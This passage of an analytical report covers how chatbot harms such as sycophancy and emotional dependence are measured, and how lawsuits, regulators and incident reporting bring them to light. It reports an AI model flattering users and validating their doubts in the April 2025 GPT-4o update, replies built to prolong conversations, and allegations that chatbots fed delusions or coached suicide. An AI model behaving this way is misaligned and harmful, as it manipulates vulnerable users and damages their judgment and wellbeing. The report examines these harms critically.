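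The imperfect classifier is also more useful in a randomised comparison, because false alarms should be about equally common in both groups. At the earlier rates of 0.12% and 0.18% for the two versions, the classifier would flag 1.11% and 1.16% of users. Detecting that difference would take about 617,000 users per group, compared with about 65,000 accurate survey answers, but a large provider could do it without surveying anyone. The provider would have to check that the new version had not changed the classifier's error rate, for example by encouraging all users to write more warmly.

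The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased time with other people, even though most participants mainly used AI for productivity. A provider that looked only for emotional conversations would probably have missed this effect.

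### The flattering update of April 2025

A provider can run a randomised comparison and still miss a problem, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried several versions on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Managers released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it "felt off" because it was too eager to continue conversations and praise people.

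| Signal | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Generally good results, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users liked the new version and returned more often |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Public complaints after release | Users objected to absurd flattery within days |

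OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that releasing the update was "the wrong call" and that the trial lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The trial measured whether people liked the model and came back, and both can rise when a model flatters people or when they become dependent on it. Randomisation would have shown that the update caused the extra visits, but not whether those visits were good for anyone.

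Sharma and colleagues found the same problem with ratings at Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgments or decisions. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the model's advice and showed signs of regret.

The public complaints alerted OpenAI to the problem because the flattery was blatant, but they were less useful for judging milder cases. OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

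OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance, and promised to block a release over worrying behaviour even if users like the model. It has also looked for problems it did not anticipate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then look for a cause in the model's replies. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the model ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue.

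The method recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone, so it could help compare updates. But it starts from users who become unhappy, so it may miss cases where someone enjoys flattery or is content to rely on a chatbot.

### The surveillance objection

People may be less willing to ask for help if a provider searches private conversations for signs of distress. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find even Clio invasive. A system that estimates prevalence can also be used to identify people if the provider keeps the link between labels and accounts.

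Providers already act on some private conversations. OpenAI sends certain chats about harming others to human reviewers, who can ban the user. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with disturbing messages. One woman said she used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. Sending reviewers millions of false alarms about emotional reliance would expose more private conversations and leave less time for emergencies.

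To detect dependence, a provider has to link a person's conversations, which Clio's privacy rules are designed to avoid. OpenAI now carries safety summaries from one conversation to the next, but only for risks of self-harm or harm to others. Extending them to dependence might help the model respond better to the man in case B, but it would also create a record of his emotional life.

The provider can measure dependence across the population without such a file. Its software could label each day's use, calculate whether a user's signs of dependence were increasing, and delete the daily labels. Staff would see only how many users on each version had a rising trend. OpenAI's earlier study of heavy voice users calculated individual trends in a similar way. Acting on one person's trend is harder to justify without consent, so a provider could let users see their own trends and decide what to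 do.

### The conflict of interest and outside checks

A provider that finds its product makes people dependent may have to give up some of the use that earns it money. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Users often do return because it is useful, but the measure cannot distinguish them from users who have tried and failed to stop.

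The conflict has already affected decisions. OpenAI's study with MIT led researchers to suggest break reminders during very long sessions. Some staff thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed and was revived only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

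Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest when they measure their own products, but both have published unfavorable findings, so their figures are not worthless. Still, they choose the definitions, the classifiers and which results to release. Anthropic used Claude models to rate conversations with Claude, and these raters may share the blind spots of the model they are judging. OpenAI trained its model to follow the company's definitions of a good reply, then used the same definitions to measure the improvement.

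An outside examiner would first have to test the classifier. It could draw its own sample of flagged and unflagged users and have independent clinicians label them. It could also check for missed cases by creating accounts for simulated users who gradually become reliant, without telling the provider which accounts they were. If the classifier flagged 900 out of 1,000, its sensitivity for such users would be between 88% and 92%. Real users may be harder to recognise, so this range would probably be an upper limit on its sensitivity for them.

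In a comparison of model versions, the examiner would choose which outcomes to measure in advance, as an auditor would, and confirm that the provider assigned users randomly and counted everyone in their original group.

Comparing providers would require a common test. Sharma and colleagues have published their classifier's instructions so that other companies can use them, but a company could still get a lower rate by using them with a less capable model or by excluding more conversations at the first stage. The examiner would therefore have to specify the model and the first-stage exclusions too.

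It would also have to begin before the provider deletes the transcripts. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated to study the trend over a year. Keeping every transcript for longer would make checking easier, but it would also make a data breach worse. A provider could instead run an agreed classifier each month and keep the totals for each model version. An examiner would check a sample before the provider deletes the transcripts.

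## Lawsuits, regulators' information orders and incident reports

A provider decides which of its measurements to publish, unless a court or regulator makes it hand over the rest. American lawsuits have forced Meta and TikTok to hand over internal measurements, and researchers have used them to check what the two companies told EU regulators.

### Safety tools that hardly anyone used

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the companies' EU risk assessments with internal documents from lawsuits over harm to children. TikTok's assessments present screen-time tools as an important protection but give few details about whether they work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary of the comparison, *Measuring Risk I*, gives some of the missing figures. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks and at most 1.8% turned on sleep reminders.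 In March 2025, only 0.15% of minors on Facebook were in its parental supervision programme. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder.

TikTok's managers also limited the tools' effect, at first accepting a new screen-time tool only if it cut time on the app by no more than 5%. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, and a 5% cut from 242 minutes is about 12 minutes. In TikTok's own experiment, minors' use fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. One employee warned that the tools could reduce advertising revenue.

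TikTok had much better measures of risk than it gave the EU. It classed six or more hours of use a day as objectively harmful, and it knew that a quarter of users aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Its EU assessment reported that 2.6 million people had filtered hashtags or keywords, which does not show whether filtering helped them.

The court documents have weaknesses too. Most of those released so far support the plaintiffs' arguments, and the companies have not had a full chance to respond. Some predate current safety features, and some cover only American users. The figures can be hard to interpret. In one expert report, nearly 9 million American minors exceed 3.5 hours of use a day, while in another, 10 million users exceed six hours. Chapman and Steinberg presume that the second figure also covers American minors, but the number of children above six hours cannot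 be larger than the number above 3.5. TikTok equated six hours with its 99th percentile, so the 10 million are more likely to be 1% of about a billion users worldwide.

### How company files become public

American courts let each side demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A typical case goes through five stages:

1. Someone sues, and both sides must keep relevant records, including ones they would normally delete.
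2. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim.
3. If the case continues, the lawyers request documents and data, and question employees under oath.
4. The company marks sensitive material as confidential, so that only the lawyers, their experts and the court can see it.
5. Some of it becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing or uses it at trial, unless the judge keeps it sealed.

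Lawsuits can take years to make documents public. One complaint against Meta dates from January 2022, and the school districts' filing that released many of the documents came in November 2025.

A settlement can end the process before the last stage. TikTok and Snap settled the first case in the co-ordinated California proceedings just before trial. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that YouTube settled another case on confidential terms a month before trial. Other cases have reached a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors.

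Discovery can also reach private chatbot conversations on a large scale. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. If a particular kind of harmful reply occurs in 0.15% of conversations, a representative sample of that size would contain about 30,000 examples. But the publishers' lawyers received the conversations to look for copied articles, not to study users' well-being.

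### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that his extensive and intimate conversations with the app's characters had led to his death.

In the May 2025 ruling on the company's free speech defence, the judge was cautious about extending protection to the chatbot's replies at such an early stage, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, less accurately describes the ruling as if it had settled that the replies are not protected speech. The judge also kept Google and the founders in the case because Garcia had made sufficient allegations against them, but had not yet decided whether any of those allegations were true.

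The parties then agreed to settle, so no court will decide in this case whether the app caused the death. The suit may still have influenced the product. In November 2025, after this and several similar suits, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

The company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company. It could also transfer the stored conversations, a valuable record of how people use companion chatbots, to a new owner.

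### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached him towards his death, that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company did not intervene.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

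The parents and OpenAI are describing the same conversations, and both counts could be right. California's SB 243 will require a count of crisis referrals, and one such teenager could account for more than 100 of them.

The case also drew attention to how OpenAI's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a fault that testers could miss by checking only single replies. OpenAI acknowledged the fault on the day the parents sued and introduced parental controls the following month.

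In February 2026, before any court had ruled on the facts, a judge grouped Raine with 11 other cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to manage them, and OpenAI could not challenge the complaints in the meantime. Raine's father had opposed the grouping, while OpenAI supported it. In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

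### The later suits

Seven of the 12 cases date from 6 November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died by suicide. Others say they survived delusions induced by GPT-4o, and report involuntary hospital treatment, debt or damage to their careers.

In their request to group the cases, which the San Francisco Superior Court later granted, the plaintiffs blame psychological dependence on features of ChatGPT's design: its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. A good risk assessment would examine most of these features. Internal experiments on them could be the most valuable evidence to come out of the litigation, if the cases get far enough to produce it and the results become public.

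Some suits concern violence against other people:

- A man killed his mother and then himself. Relatives allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to end one of the two suits over the deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
- A woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
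- Victims of the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed 30 suits in September. Edelson PC (2026), the firm representing them, cites a Guardian article on their allegation that ChatGPT induced the attack.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and generated false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Like the head teacher in case A, she had reason to complain about conversations she could not see, and notice and takedown would not have given her access to them.

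Plaintiffs kept filing new suits in the second half of 2026, and the claims described here are all allegations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a November suit against Google alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

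Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, and Texas has filed a similar suit (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite the products' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

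The state suits could cover more people than private ones, because a state suing over misleading safety claims can often win without proving that the product injured a particular person. The state could therefore use evidence about millions of users, including people like the man in case B who would never sue.

### What plaintiffs still have to prove

The plaintiffs in the 12 California cases are applying traditional product liability law to a new technology, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Under that law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. If the court decided that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the plaintiffs would probably have to prove negligence.

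A new EU product liability directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. The disclosure power could be an important change, because European courts have traditionally allowed much less disclosure than American ones.

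Even with full disclosure, it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused one person's dependence. In the earlier example of two model versions, the new one had 9,000 dependent users, of whom about 6,000 would have been dependent anyway. If nothing else distinguishes these users, the chance that the new version caused any one user's dependence is about one in three. Civil courts usually require a probability above one half. On these figures alone, all 9,000 would lose their cases, including the roughly 3,000 whom the new version had harmed.

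The man in case B could add evidence about himself, such as his four months of transcripts and his friends' testimony. But his transcripts contain no shocking replies. A lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds would probably prefer a client with a clearer injury, so the man's case might never reach discovery.

### Compulsory questions from regulators

Regulators can demand information without waiting for a lawsuit. Several have done so with chatbots:

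| Regulator | Companies | Subject | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), September 2025 | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI | How they earn money from engagement, and how they test for and reduce harm, especially to children | The questions, and possibly a report combining the answers |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner, October 2025 | Character.AI, Nomi, Chai, Chub AI | How they protect children from sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm | Summaries of the answers |
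| European Commission, March 2024 | Bing, Google Search and six social media services | Risks of generative AI, including to elections, minors and mental well-being | An announcement of the request |

The FTC issued its orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders ask how companies monitor harm before and after release, so the answers could include experiments and usage trends like those in the TikTok documents. But the public may have to wait years to see them. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

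The Australian regulator has used its powers to get useful information that X had not volunteered. In January 2024 it reported that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide since Elon Musk bought the company, and its safety engineers by 80%. But companies don't always answer properly, even when they are required to. The regulator had already fined X A$610,500 for failing to do so with some earlier questions.

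In May 2024 the European Commission followed up its request to Bing by ordering Microsoft to supply internal documents about the risks of Copilot. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Retention orders would be especially useful for chatbots, because providers may delete transcripts and withdraw old models before an investigation begins.

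The Commission can now send OpenAI such requests about ChatGPT under the DSA. If it asks how OpenAI protects users from dependence, it may get a list of features, as it did in the risk assessments. It would learn more by asking for the full register of experiments, which an auditor should also request.

### Reporting harm like a drug's side effects

Drug regulators have decades of experience with harms that clinical trials missed. In the EU, doctors, pharmacists and patients can all report a suspected side effect, and the manufacturer must pass on serious cases within 15 days. No one has to prove that the drug was responsible. The reports go into a shared database, where analysts look for combinations of drug and symptom that appear more often than expected.

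A similar register for chatbots might work as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Reports of withdrawing from friends | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One companion app | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

Withdrawal from friends makes up 5% of the reports about the app and 1% of those about other chatbots. The ratio of these shares, which drug analysts call the proportional reporting ratio, is 5. This example easily meets a common rule for treating a result as a signal, which requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation.

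A signal is only a reason to investigate, because the ratio depends on what else people report. If 2,400 users complained about the app's prices, withdrawal would fall to 1% of the app's reports and the signal would disappear, even though nobody's situation had improved. News coverage of a lawsuit could create a false signal by prompting more people to report the same problem.

Chatbot incident reporting also lacks the professionals that drug reporting depends on. A doctor knows what she prescribed and may see the patient again, but a chatbot user usually has nobody in that role. Therapists and emergency departments could help if they routinely asked about chatbot use. Reports would also need the date and model version, much as reports on vaccines and other biological medicines should include the batch number.

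Some people already complain to general consumer agencies. Wired obtained 200 complaints about ChatGPT that Americans had sent to the FTC by August 2025. Many were about ordinary problems such as cancelling subscriptions, but a handful described delusions or other psychological harm. Two hundred complaints in almost three years is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### What the AI Act requires

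The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. Under the voluntary code that OpenAI signed, developers should send a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. They should report even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model contributed.

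The code expects developers to look for incidents beyond their own logs, for example in news coverage and police reports. It also expects their incident reports to describe related patterns, including near misses. Reporting patterns is a good idea for chatbots because a provider could report how many other users had received replies like those in a fatal case.

But the developer decides whether the suspicion is strong enough and does not have to publish the report. The duty falls on the developer of the model, so the maker of a small companion app built on someone else's model may have nothing to report. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, but an ordinary companion chatbot is not usually one of them. Case B would probably fall outside both duties, because losing touch with friends is not in itself serious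 harm to health.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Lawsuits and incident reports do not show how common a harm is, because they leave out people who used the product without being harmed. The worst outcomes also receive the most attention. Most of the private suits described here involve a death, violence or a severe mental health crisis, whereas dependence is likely to be much less dramatic for most people.

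ChatGPT has so many users that many would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 out of 800 million weekly users would die by suicide annually. Many would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand because they used it every week. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, but reports of individual deaths would not reveal the increase. They would not reveal a decrease either, because nobody files a report when a conversation persuades someone to call a friend.

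Individual cases are still valuable because they can show how a safeguard fails, even without data on how many conversations go safely. For example, the Raine transcripts can show how ChatGPT responded over months of conversation, and engineers can test whether current models respond the same way.

Case C would not produce a lawsuit or an incident report. The update changed the opinions of 300,000 users without their knowledge, and courts do not normally award damages for a changed opinion. A state could sue if the provider had falsely advertised its model as neutral, but it would first need evidence of the slant. A regulator could obtain that evidence through an information order if the provider had compared the old and new models. If the provider had not, it would truthfully answer that no such data exist.
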